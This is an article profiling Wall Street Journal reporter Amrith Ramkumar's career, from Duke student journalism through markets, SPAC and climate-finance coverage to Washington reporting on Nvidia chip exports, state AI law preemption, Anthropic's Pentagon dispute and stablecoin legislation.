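# Amrith Ramkumar: from markets reporter to Washington tech policy reporter at the Wall Street Journal

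## Career from Duke to the Washington bureau

Amrith Ramkumar is a Wall Street Journal reporter who covers technology and cryptocurrency policy from Washington. This includes artificial intelligence (AI), particularly US government limits on selling AI technology abroad. Ramkumar joined the paper as an intern in 2017 and covered markets, then climate finance, before moving to the Washington beat. They were still at the Journal in September 2026, when Geoff Bennett interviewed them for PBS News' *AI researcher warns companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026).

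The fullest outline of Ramkumar's career is *Amrith Ramkumar*, an undated biography on the conference site of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It lists Ramkumar's beats but gives only one date, 2017. The other dates come from Duke University's student newspaper, a trade site that covers business journalists, and stories with Ramkumar's byline.

### Student journalism at Duke

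Ramkumar grew up in Norman, Oklahoma, and arrived at Duke in the fall of 2013 with law school in mind. They knew very little about journalism and expected to write only a few stories, they recalled in *Hooked from the start*, a farewell column for the student daily The Chronicle. They began with women's golf and football, took assignments nobody else wanted, and were editing the paper's sports blog by the end of their first year.

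The Chronicle's staff elected Ramkumar, then a sophomore, editor-in-chief in February 2015 for a one-year term starting that May (The Chronicle, 2015). The job included serving as president of the Duke Student Publishing Company, which publishes the paper independently of the university. Ramkumar had worked in the sports department rather than news, and told the paper that the biggest challenge would be learning the parts of journalism they had not learned from covering sports.

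A year later, Ramkumar returned to sports. According to The Chronicle's *Ramkumar elected sports editor of V. 112* (2016), the sports department chose them in March 2016 to run a staff of about 30, with a term beginning on April 27. Ramkumar conceded in their column that many people found it odd to hold the two jobs in that order. Besides sports, their last year included a five-part series on Duke's outgoing president and more investigative work than before.

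The two election stories differ slightly on what Ramkumar studied. In the 2015 story, he was a double major in political science and statistics. In the 2016 story, statistics was a minor, alongside a certificate in policy journalism and media studies. This looks like a change of plan rather than an error. He graduated in 2017.

Roush (2022), in *Ramkumar to cover climate finance for WSJ*, lists an internship at Bloomberg News and one at the Journal. According to the CNAS biography, the Journal internship was in markets coverage and came after graduation. The Bloomberg internship was therefore probably during college, but neither source gives its date or the date the Journal internship became a permanent job.

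### Markets and the SPAC boom

As a markets reporter in New York, Ramkumar covered stocks and commodities, including the battery metals lithium and cobalt. In October 2020, for example, Ramkumar reported that technology companies were on course to end the year at nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, above the previous record of 37% in 1999. Benton Institute's *Amrith Ramkumar*, a page summarizing the story, attributes the figures to a Dow Jones Market Data analysis of 30 years of annual market values. Apple alone made up more than 7% of the index.

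The comparison with 1999 implied a warning, because the dot-com crash began the following year. It also depended on a broad definition of technology, ranging from phone makers to social-media platforms. S&P puts the big social-media companies in a different sector, so the official technology share was lower.

His other major subject in these years was the special-purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, a listed shell that raises money to merge with a private firm and take it public. A sponsor pays to set up the shell and sells its shares on a stock exchange to investors who do not yet know what it will buy. The sponsor then looks for a company. If a merger goes through, the private firm takes the shell's place on the exchange without holding its own initial public offering. If the sponsor finds nothing within the time limit, usually two years, the shell closes and the shareholders get their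 money back.

The arrangement is contentious because of the sponsor's reward, which is typically a fifth of the SPAC's stock once a merger closes, according to Reuters' *Palihapitiya to wind down two SPACs as choppy markets drag valuations* (2022). A sponsor who closes no merger gets none of that stock and loses the setup costs. A sponsor can therefore profit from a deal that turns out badly for everyone else, and may become more willing to accept a mediocre company as the deadline approaches.

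By the end of 2021 there was a great deal of money in this position. In a December story, Ramkumar and a Journal colleague, Eliot Brown, reported on the cash waiting to go into startups. PYMNTS's *Investor Cash Plentiful for Startups Despite Lofty Values, Shaky Success* (2021) reproduces the Journal's figures, which came from the data firms Preqin and SPAC Research:

| Type of fund | Money available, December 2021 |
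|---|---|
| Private equity | over $312 billion |
| General venture capital | about $260 billion |
| SPACs | $156 billion |
| Early-stage venture capital | $136 billion |
| Late-stage venture capital | $40.5 billion |

The total is a little over $900 billion, of which SPACs held about a sixth. About three-quarters of the 200 companies that had gone public through a SPAC were trading below their listing price, and close to 40 had lost more than half their value. Mike Ryan, who runs a financial analytics company, told the Journal that there was plenty of capital and that the problem was choosing the wrong company or price. Ryan also chaired the board of a SPAC, which may have influenced his view.

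### Climate finance, with SPACs still in the picture

On January 31, 2022, Roush announced on the trade site Talking Biz News that the Journal had moved Ramkumar to climate finance. This is Ramkumar's only change of beat with a firm date. The new beat covered how investors were paying for the shift away from fossil fuels, mostly through deals and fundraising rounds. It also included ESG investing, which is investing based partly on companies' environmental, social and governance records.

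Ramkumar still wrote about SPACs after changing beats. That September, nearly eight months later, Ramkumar reported that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya was winding down two of them. Palihapitiya had been one of the best-known promoters of SPACs and had used them to take the space-tourism company Virgin Galactic and the online lender SoFi public. The two shells had raised $460 million and $1.15 billion in October 2020. Reuters quoted Palihapitiya as having looked at more than 100 targets without closing a deal before the October 14 deadline. The money went back to shareholders. Winding down the shells meant giving up a sponsor's stake that, on the usual terms, would have been worth about $400 million at the listing price. But Palihapitiya told the Journal that the firm, Social Capital, had made about $750 million from sponsoring half a dozen other SPAC deals.

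The two beats also overlapped in subject matter. Many clean-energy startups had gone public through SPACs, and electric-car makers now needed the metals Ramkumar had covered as commodities. Battery recycling combined these subjects, and Ramkumar wrote two stories about it, a year apart.

*Battery Recycling Race Heats Up After Inflation Reduction Act* (2022) appeared in the Journal on September 14, six days before the Palihapitiya news. It covered Ascend Elements, a startup that recycles used lithium-ion batteries into components for new ones. Investors including Jaguar Land Rover and the South Korean battery maker SK were putting in more than $300 million, partly as debt, at a valuation above $500 million. Recycling was attractive because new American mines faced local opposition and could take a decade to open. The Inflation Reduction Act, the climate law Congress had passed that August,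 added to the appeal by tying tax credits for electric cars to how much of the battery material came from the United States or its trade partners.

By the following September, Ascend had raised another $460 million and its valuation had roughly tripled, to about $1.5 billion. Ramkumar (2023) reported this in *Investors Flock to Battery Recyclers in Hunt for Climate Law Winners*, along with a $1 billion round that valued a rival, Redwood Materials, at more than $5 billion. Most recyclers were not yet profitable. Meghan Sharp, whose fund Decarbonization Partners had joined the Ascend round, said the companies would eventually have to thrive without significant subsidies.

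The story's figures show how far off that was. The federal government had picked Ascend as a candidate for about $480 million in grants, slightly more than the private funding round Sharp had just joined. Ascend planned to put both toward a factory in Kentucky. Other recyclers had government loan commitments, and the climate law had created a market where unprofitable companies could sell their tax credits for cash. The wind and solar developer Invenergy had just agreed to sell $580 million in tax credits to Bank of America.

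Ramkumar also contrasted the recyclers' good fortune with the recent bankruptcy filings of three clean-energy companies: the electric-truck maker Lordstown Motors, the indoor-farming firm AppHarvest and the bus maker Proterra. All three had gone public through SPAC mergers in 2020 and 2021, during the boom he had covered as a markets reporter before moving to climate.

Ramkumar also wrote repeatedly about hydrogen. One story covered private investment in companies that make the gas with lower emissions, including Monolith, a Nebraska firm that splits natural gas into hydrogen and carbon black, a powder used in tires and paint. The online magazine C3 summarized the story and credited BlackRock and NextEra with investing more than $300 million. But according to the passage it quotes, TPG's climate fund and Decarbonization Partners, a joint venture of BlackRock and Singapore's Temasek, led the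 round, and NextEra was one of several earlier backers who invested again. Another story was about Electric Hydrogen, a startup that had redesigned the electrolyzer, the machine that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Ramkumar warned that its "success or failure won't be known for years."

In *Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar on Financing the Clean Energy Transition*, an episode of the Path to Zero podcast on the propane industry's website, Ramkumar said the climate law had made hydrogen and carbon capture "much more investable and financeable." The episode is undated, but its notes call the battery-recycling story recent, so it probably comes from the fall of 2022. The fundraising rounds support his judgment about investors, but the Electric Hydrogen story left open whether the technologies would work at a price customers would pay.

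### The move to Washington

Ramkumar moved from climate finance to tech policy sometime between September 5, 2023, when the second recycling story ran, and 2025, by which time their byline was on stories about the Trump administration's policy on chip exports. They also moved from New York to Washington, since Protiviti's *Amrith Ramkumar*, an undated profile from the climate years, places them in New York.

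The profiles do not narrow this window, and they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The CNAS and Path to Zero biographies describe the SPAC years in almost the same words, including the mention of lithium and cobalt. Both probably draw on a biography that Ramkumar or the Journal supplied, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Roush's brief post mentions stocks and commodities but omits SPACs, which the other profiles describe as a main part of the markets job. *Amrith Ramkumar*, an entry in the media database Reporters.io, lists tech, crypto policy, climate and clean energy as coverage areas but gives no dates. Such profiles can establish which beats a reporter has held and sometimes when, but readers need the stories themselves to learn what the reporter found out and with whom.

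The profiles also don't make clear whether Ramkumar covered crypto or AI first. CNAS lists "tech and crypto policy" as a single assignment that includes AI, and the Reporters.io entry uses the same pairing. Ramkumar probably started covering both subjects at the same time, but a profile written later would describe the beat this way even if one had come some months before the other.

Three terms recur in Ramkumar's Washington reporting. A stablecoin is a crypto token designed to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar, and Congress has debated how to regulate stablecoin issuers. Preemption is federal action that overrides or blocks state laws, in his coverage those on AI. Export controls are government rules that require permission to sell certain technology abroad, in his coverage mainly the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models.

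That last category has grown. In January 2025, in one of its final acts, the Biden administration began requiring approval to export certain information about AI models and to set up large AI computing facilities overseas, Fitch and Lin (2025) reported in the Journal article *U.S. Targets China With New AI Curbs, Overriding Nvidia's Objections*. By 2026 the government had also applied export controls to individual AI models. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fable and Mythos are back* that the government had lifted the controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic without setting transparent rules for the release of future ones.

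## Reporting on chip exports and Trump's dealings with companies

Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, and much of Ramkumar's export reporting concerns where it may sell them. Since 2022 the US government has kept the company's best chips out of China, partly because it feared they would help the Chinese military. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that fell within the limits. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent much of 2025 lobbying President Trump to loosen those limits.

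Ramkumar and several Journal colleagues covered that lobbying through the year. Ramkumar's social-media posts are useful for finding the titles of their stories, but they include only the ones Ramkumar chose to share.

### Nvidia's access to China

The H20, a chip Nvidia designed for Chinese customers, had been a top seller in China since 2024. The Commerce Department restricted it in April 2025 and backed down in July. The Journal's Raffaele Huang and Amrith Ramkumar (2025) reported in *Nvidia wins ok to sell AI chip to China again* that the administration had assured Nvidia it could resume sales, days after Jensen Huang met Trump. The Commerce Department still had to grant the licenses, and Nvidia's most advanced chips remained off limits.

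Nvidia announced the news itself, including the administration's promise of licenses, so the Journal story was not a scoop. Kurtenbach (2025) reported the same announcement for the Associated Press in *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*. The Journal story put more weight on the meeting with Trump. In the version that ran in the Indian newspaper Mint, the subheadline says that Huang's case "proves persuasive." The timing makes that plausible, but an account from someone who was in the room would be stronger evidence.

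In August the White House agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China if it gave the government 15% of the revenue. The Financial Times first reported the arrangement. Trump then confirmed it, saying he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. Ramkumar covered the deal and discussed it on a Slate podcast.

The deal was strange because export licenses are supposed to be decided on security grounds. A payment to the US Treasury does not make the H20 safer if the chip would help China's military, and there is little reason to restrict it otherwise. Critics also pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Supporters could answer that the chip was well behind Nvidia's best, so the government was charging for a sale it could tolerate.

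The money was slow to arrive. Gordon (2025) reported in *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China* that the company was still uncertain about its sales there in late August. Huang had called China a $50 billion opportunity. A 15% cut of that would be $7.5 billion, but only if Nvidia could sell the chips and Chinese companies wanted them. By the fall, Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the models Washington had approved.

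Huang next sought permission to sell Blackwell chips, which were far more powerful than the H20, to China. Trump was about to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea. After the meeting on October 30, Trump told reporters that the two had discussed chips but not approval of Blackwell sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025).

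Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan (2025) gave an answer a few days later in *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia’s push to export AI chips to China*. Trump had wanted to discuss Huang's request, they reported, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other top officials told him the sales would strengthen China's AI data centers and threaten national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also opposed them. The administration was already preparing other concessions in return for Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. With nearly all his senior advisers opposed, Trump dropped the subject.

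This story added more to the public record than the other three Nvidia stories, but it is also the hardest to check because it relies on unnamed current and former administration officials. It describes the outcome as a victory for Rubio and the other advisers, who would have had a reason to tell reporters about it. The officials' account is at least consistent with what Trump had already said on the record.

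The story also gives Nvidia's side of the dispute, which is that Blackwell exports could bring in tens of billions of dollars and help keep Chinese AI companies "hooked on Nvidia's technology." Rubio's argument assumes that China would fall behind without the chips, while Nvidia's assumes that China would build its own. *Daily*, a chip industry newsletter, carried evidence for both that same month. It included reports that the Chinese technology company Baidu had unveiled two AI chips for release in 2026 and 2027, and that its rival Tencent blamed chip shortages for slower growth in its cloud business.

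In mid-November the Journal reported that Amazon was joining Microsoft, another of Nvidia's biggest customers, in supporting the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia opposed. The bill would make chip companies satisfy American demand before selling to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The bill, Nvidia's opposition and Microsoft's support were already public. In Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025), Senator Jim Banks, the bill's lead co-sponsor, said in October that he and his allies had made it "stronger in a lot of ways."

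The new information was that officials in Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staffers they backed the bill, according to a Reuters summary in Business Recorder, *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). The Journal attributed its reporting to people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify it, and Amazon did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. Anthropic also supported the bill, while Meta, Google and Trump had taken no position.

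All of these companies had commercial interests that could bias their views on national security. Amazon and Microsoft buy enormous numbers of Nvidia chips, and the bill would have put American buyers like them ahead of Chinese ones. Amazon also designs AI chips. Nvidia said the bill would restrict competition and leave other countries with less computing power, but the company also stood to lose sales. The Journal story described the companies as "jockeying for favorable policy." Congress left the measure out of that year's defense bill.

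Nvidia got part of what it wanted in December 2025, when Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a chip more powerful than the H20 but less powerful than Blackwell. The government's share rose to 25%, and only "approved customers" could buy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The rules tightened in another respect on November 19, 2026, when advanced chips began to need a license if they sit in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported that month. In early December, Congress was considering stricter controls in its next defense bill, according to The Washington Sun.

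### The delayed sale to the United Arab Emirates

Washington also restricted chip sales to some friendly countries. On a trip to the Middle East in May 2025, Trump championed an agreement to supply the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips over several years. Most would go to data centers run by American companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft. About a fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Chip Exports to UAE Led by Trump Stalled*.

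In mid-July Ramkumar and Eliot Brown reported that the agreement was stuck, in a story The Wire China (2025) lists as "National-Security Concerns Tie Up Trump's U.A.E. Chips Deal." Some US officials feared that China could get access to the chips through the Emirates, and the two governments had not settled the details. The sale to G42 was especially sensitive. Middle East Eye, summarizing the Journal story, identified G42's owner as Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser.

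By October, the Journal was reporting that money was the main obstacle to the deal. Brian Schwartz, Ramkumar and Josh Dawsey reported that Lutnick, an early supporter of the deal, wanted the Emiratis to finalize their investments in the United States before his department released any chips, according to TipRanks. Every $1 billion of chips required $1 billion of Emirati investment, according to Asianet Newsable's account of the story. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report* seems to have mistaken this ratio for the size of the deal, which it puts at up to a billion dollars, although several hundred thousand advanced chips would cost many times that.

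Sources for the October story disagreed about whether Lutnick was holding up the deal, and one senior official denied that he was. Jensen Huang and other Nvidia executives had complained privately to officials about Lutnick, according to LongPort's summary. The delay also frustrated David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, who saw chip exports as a way to keep the United States ahead. By including the official's denial, the story showed a dispute within the administration as well as between two governments.

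The Commerce Department issued its first licenses soon afterwards, for several billion dollars' worth of chips, according to Arabian Business' *US okays licenses to Nvidia to export chips to the UAE*. G42 had to wait until November, when the department authorized exports of 35,000 Blackwell processors to G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, according to the law and policy site Just Security. G42 alone had sought 100,000 a year.

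Just Security adds that the approvals came after Sheikh Tahnoon bought a stake worth half a billion dollars in a crypto venture founded by the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The purchase is an obvious conflict of interest, though the timing does not show that it influenced the decision. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Journal reported in 2026 that G42 would be able to buy chips freely for at least nine months, a much bigger opening than the earlier approvals.

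### The Intel stake and other payments

In July 2025 Ramkumar and a Journal colleague, Kara Dapena, published a story called "Big Tech's Trump Scorecard." Intel's standing with Trump changed quickly the following month. On August 7 Trump demanded that the struggling chipmaker's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over past investments in Chinese companies. Tan wrote a public letter professing loyalty to the United States and met with Trump at the White House. About two weeks after the demand, the government was becoming an Intel shareholder, according to Fortune (2025).

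Ramkumar covered the government's stake in Intel, which the government paid for by converting grants into shares. It received 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion, according to Gulf Daily News. It paid $20.47 a share when Intel had closed at $24.80, an immediate paper gain of about $1.9 billion. Intel kept its funding but gave up equity for money it had expected as grants, and the new shares diluted its existing owners.

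Ramkumar also wrote about government fees in 2025. Investors taking over TikTok's American business were to pay the government several billion dollars for its part in arranging the deal. The administration also set a $100,000 fee for new petitions for the H-1B, a visa for skilled foreign workers that technology companies rely on. Commerce officials discussed charging patent holders between 1% and 5% of what their patents were worth, which would have meant estimating the value of patents that nobody had ever sold.

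The H-1B and patent charges followed a general schedule, but the TikTok fee, the Intel stake and Nvidia's 15% were negotiated separately. What a company paid in those deals therefore depended partly on how well its executives got on with Trump.

### Signs of the markets background

Ramkumar spent years covering SPACs and, as might be expected, these stories often report what each side gives in a deal. The October story on the Emirates gives the ratio of investment to chips and identifies the condition holding up delivery. The story on the GAIN AI Act presents a national-security bill as a dispute between a supplier and its customers. Even the brief H20 story mentions that Nvidia had just become the first company worth more than $4 trillion and, as an investor would, calls its trouble selling in China one of its "few weak spots."

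It is harder to say how much of this is Ramkumar's doing. The Journal is a business newspaper, and its reporters would probably include prices and valuations whatever they had covered before. Ramkumar also shared the byline on most of these stories, so it is unclear who found a particular figure. The most revealing story, on the advisers who blocked the Blackwell sales, depended on officials willing to describe private conversations with the president. A background in commodities would not have helped much with that kind of political reporting.

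Eliot Brown, who wrote the July story on the Emirates with Ramkumar, had also worked with him on the 2021 story about the cash waiting to go into startups.

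## Reporting on AI rules, Anthropic and crypto legislation

While some Trump officials argued over which countries could buy American chips, others were deciding how much to regulate AI at home. Ramkumar covered two disputes about this, both involving Anthropic. One was over whether Washington could stop states from passing their own AI laws, and the other was over how much say an AI company should have in how the government uses its products.

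### The fight over state AI laws

In July 2025 Ramkumar reported on the failure of a proposed ban on state AI laws and the Republican split it exposed. The ban began as a ten-year moratorium in Trump's tax and spending bill. Because Senate rules limited that bill to budget matters, Senator Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband grants, so states that regulated AI risked losing money. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the ban, argued that Cruz's wording probably put the whole $42.5 billion broadband program at risk, not just the $500 million the bill would add.

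Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version and then turned against it. She said it could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." *New Laws Show How States Are Checking AI Developers* (Marshall, Elliott and Wood, 2025) noted that the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban. That margin makes the opposition look more united than it was, because Cruz voted for removal after the compromise collapsed. *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban* (2025), an Associated Press story published by MPR News, attributed the defeat to divisions among Republicans.

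Supporters of preemption argue that a company offering the same chatbot in every state would rather follow one law than fifty, and that small companies would struggle most with fifty. But Congress had passed no national law to replace the state laws it would block, so for the time being a ban would have left AI companies with very few AI-specific rules.

Supporters of preemption tried again that fall. Congress left it out of the annual defense bill, and the White House returned to an executive order it had floated in November, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). In December, Ramkumar reported on the industry campaign that preceded the proposed order. Trump signed the order on December 11, warning that a patchwork of state laws could hold the country back in the AI race, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump moves to stop states from passing AI laws*.

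The order was much weaker than the ban, because a president cannot cancel a state law by decree; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Alasdair Phillips-Robins said in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that the order gave agencies a list of tasks and "doesn't really do anything by itself" except put political pressure on Congress and the states. The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in federal court, according to State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*. Phillips-Robins thought such cases could take years.

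The political pressure worked faster, at least in some Republican states. A Utah bill died in early 2026 after the White House sent a memo attacking it. In Florida, the House speaker refused to take up a bill that Governor Ron DeSantis supported and the state Senate had passed. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) describes both cases. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, who blamed the memo for the Utah defeat, had wanted the bill to pass, but the timing supports her account.

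Republican and Democratic lawmakers in other states were still regulating AI in June 2026, as Levy (2026) reported in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*. In March the White House had asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to The Next Web (2026). By June it was offering to support other technology bills, including ones on children's online safety and deepfakes, if Congress overrode some state AI laws. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 ban, was leading the negotiations, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026).

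### Dario Amodei and David Sacks

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was a prominent opponent of the 2025 ban. That June he called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument." In September Ramkumar and a Journal colleague, Berber Jin, wrote about Amodei's feud with David Sacks, then the White House AI and crypto czar.

Amodei is a scientist who left OpenAI in 2020 over safety concerns and co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sacks is a venture capitalist with longstanding ties to Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. He has since moved from the czar's job to a presidential advisory committee.

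Amodei argues for regulation because of how much harm AI could do and how fast it is improving. He has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 25%, according to the news site illuminem, and has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He wants enforceable standards for transparency and safety testing. In March 2025 he also recommended classified channels where companies and the government could discuss the risks of powerful models. He might not trust companies to hold back voluntarily, perhaps because of Anthropic's experience. In 2022 the company decided not to release an early version of Claude for fear of starting a race, but OpenAI started one by releasing ChatGPT.

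Sacks is more worried that fear of AI will produce rules that slow innovation and fall hardest on startups and open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. A company as large as Anthropic can afford lawyers and safety testers. Sacks therefore accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, or using fear to win rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. He was still making this argument in August 2026, when he said Amodei wanted a DMV for AI, referring to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. Fortune (2026) countered that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

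It is more useful to ask whom a given rule would cover than to weigh motives, since Anthropic would benefit from rules that kept competitors out and Sacks comes from a business that invests in startups. Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in an October 2025 reply on X to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Amodei responded with a statement about the company's work with the government, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He pointed out that SB 53, a California safety law Anthropic had backed, exempts smaller companies from most of its requirements. That answers the concern about startups fairly well, but it does less to answer Sacks's complaint that Amodei wants to give the government too much power.

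Anthropic also said it wanted a national standard, so the two men agreed that Washington should set the rules. They disagreed about how strict the rules should be and whether states should have to wait for them.

Ramkumar and Jin's story mainly profiled Amodei, with Sacks as his opponent. According to Crouse's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (2025), it portrayed Amodei as the face of "the historically liberal wing of Silicon Valley." Fudzilla's *Anthropic at odds with Trump's AI Tsar* (2025) says the Journal treated the feud as the main ideological divide in AI, with safety and regulation on one side and speed and freedom on the other.

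Many of the details that Crouse and Fudzilla picked out are political. Before the 2024 election, Amodei called Trump a "feudal warlord" in a Facebook post urging people to vote for Kamala Harris. He later dropped a law firm that had settled with Trump. Sacks took Anthropic's hiring of three Biden officials as a sign that the company would not go along with his agenda. Amodei told the Journal that the company's aims had nothing to do with being "woke" or opposing it.

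These details help explain the hostility, but they can make a disagreement about regulation look like one about Trump. Fudzilla contrasts Amodei with the technology executives who attended a White House dinner that September. Crouse notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia was also absent, though Huang had spent the summer winning concessions from Trump on chip exports.

In July 2025 Trump had already signed an order against "woke AI," which Ramkumar also covered. It directed federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. In *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, Goldman (2025) described the wider AI agenda Trump was promoting that week as a victory for the industry. Sacks had worked on the order, and officials close to him had looked into whether Claude was "woke." Many people thought the order was aimed at Anthropic, yet the company announced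 a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million that same month.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon contract led to a much more serious fight. In late 2025 the Defense Department began asking AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic wanted written exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering and a former Uber executive, negotiated for the Pentagon.

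The Pentagon said it had no plans to do either of these things, but the wording still mattered to both sides. Anthropic was concerned that its models were advancing quickly and that a promise to obey the law would protect only against uses the law prohibited. Michael's side held that the government must make its own national-security decisions, and that a supplier with a right to refuse lawful uses might exercise it in the middle of an operation.

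At first the public learned about the talks mainly from unnamed people. A senior administration official was the source for Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (February 15, 2026). An official also complained that Anthropic had asked whether the military used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*.

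The Pentagon and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of a conversation between Michael and Amodei. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Michael had asked Amodei in December about using Claude to stop missiles headed for the United States, and was outraged by the answer. In the account less favorable to Anthropic, Amodei said the Pentagon should check with the company first. Anthropic denied this, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called the two accounts "starkly different."

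On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Fortune (2026) reported that week that OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to allow use for all lawful purposes, though more than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter supporting Anthropic. That Friday, Trump told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic. Hegseth then announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, which restricted military contractors' use of its products. Michael had called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex," and in April Hegseth called him "an ideological lunatic," according to a June article in Fortune (2026).

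A court filing on June 30, in one of Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon, made public a set of emails between Amodei and Michael. Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban (2026) wrote about them two days later in *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*, just after Anthropic had resolved a separate dispute with the administration over its Fable 5 model. Constantin (2026), in *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart*, credits the Journal with reporting them first. The filing was public, so the Journal was first because it moved quickly.

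The emails show that Michael and Amodei were still negotiating politely in January and February while officials threatened Anthropic through the press. On January 12, Hegseth said in a speech that the military would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars," an apparent jab at Anthropic. Two days later, Michael wrote to check in after the holidays, following weeks of delay caused partly by Amodei's illness in December. On February 15, the day Axios reported that the Pentagon might cut the company off, Amodei thanked Michael for his message and added that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language." The newsletter Internal Tech Emails (2026) published the opening of that email in July.

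The emails also suggest that the two men had a real policy disagreement, though they may well have disliked each other too. As Constantin reads them, Amodei consistently ruled out the same two uses, while the Pentagon wanted to allow every lawful one. This counts against the view of Michael Horowitz, a former Defense Department official, who had described the fight as "vibes and personalities masquerading as a policy dispute." His quote appears in *A 'Vibe Battle' Shattered Pentagon's Tie with Anthropic* (2026), an unsigned blog post that seems to rewrite a Journal story from March.

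Emails are less helpful for establishing what people said aloud, so readers' conclusions about the missile exchange and the Pentagon's last offer still depend largely on which side they believe. The missile exchange was a conversation, and the Pentagon made the offer in a phone call to another Anthropic executive after Amodei did not pick up. People familiar with the call said Anthropic believed the offer would have left room for analyzing large amounts of data on US residents. Michael disputes that description.

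Anthropic's dealings with the press later became an issue in court. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in Northern California, temporarily blocked most of the government's measures against the company. She noted that the Pentagon had cited Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" in its records, and called the measures illegal retaliation for speech. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation. Lin ruled in August that the blacklisting was unlawful, but in September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

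### Chatbots, copyright and stablecoins

The administration did not oppose all AI oversight. In September 2025, Ramkumar and Emily Glazer reported on a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into chatbots and children. The commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on young users. The orders sought information and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. Concern for children's safety had also helped turn Blackburn against the ban on state laws.

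Ramkumar also covered the dispute over whether companies may train AI models on copyrighted work without permission. In its March 2026 policy framework, the White House took the position that such training "does not violate copyright laws," according to The Next Web, but the courts will decide whether that is right.

Crypto legislation moved faster than AI legislation. Ramkumar covered the Senate's 68–30 vote in June 2025 for the Genius Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins. Issuers must back every dollar of tokens with a dollar in cash or other safe assets, such as short-term Treasury debt. This is meant to ensure that holders can always get their money back. Many Democrats objected that the bill let President Trump's family keep its stake in a company that issues a stablecoin, but 18 Democrats voted for it. Trump signed the bill on July 18, 2025, less than three weeks after the Senate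 rejected the ban on state AI laws.

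## What Ramkumar says about AI risk in interviews

Ramkumar's Journal stories mostly report what officials, executives and researchers think, but broadcast hosts also ask for Ramkumar's own views. The two most useful examples are television interviews on PBS News Hour in 2026. In *Anthropic disables AI model after U.S. security directive* (June 16), Ramkumar explained why Anthropic had switched off its two newest models. In *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (September 9), Ramkumar discussed Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned the day before with a warning that AI could kill everyone.

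Two other appearances are less relevant to AI risk. Ramkumar was a guest on Slate's August 2025 podcast episode *Trump Dips into NVIDIA's Chips*, which was about Jensen Huang's efforts to sell chips to China. His CNAS biography implies that he appeared at a conference but doesn't include anything he said there.

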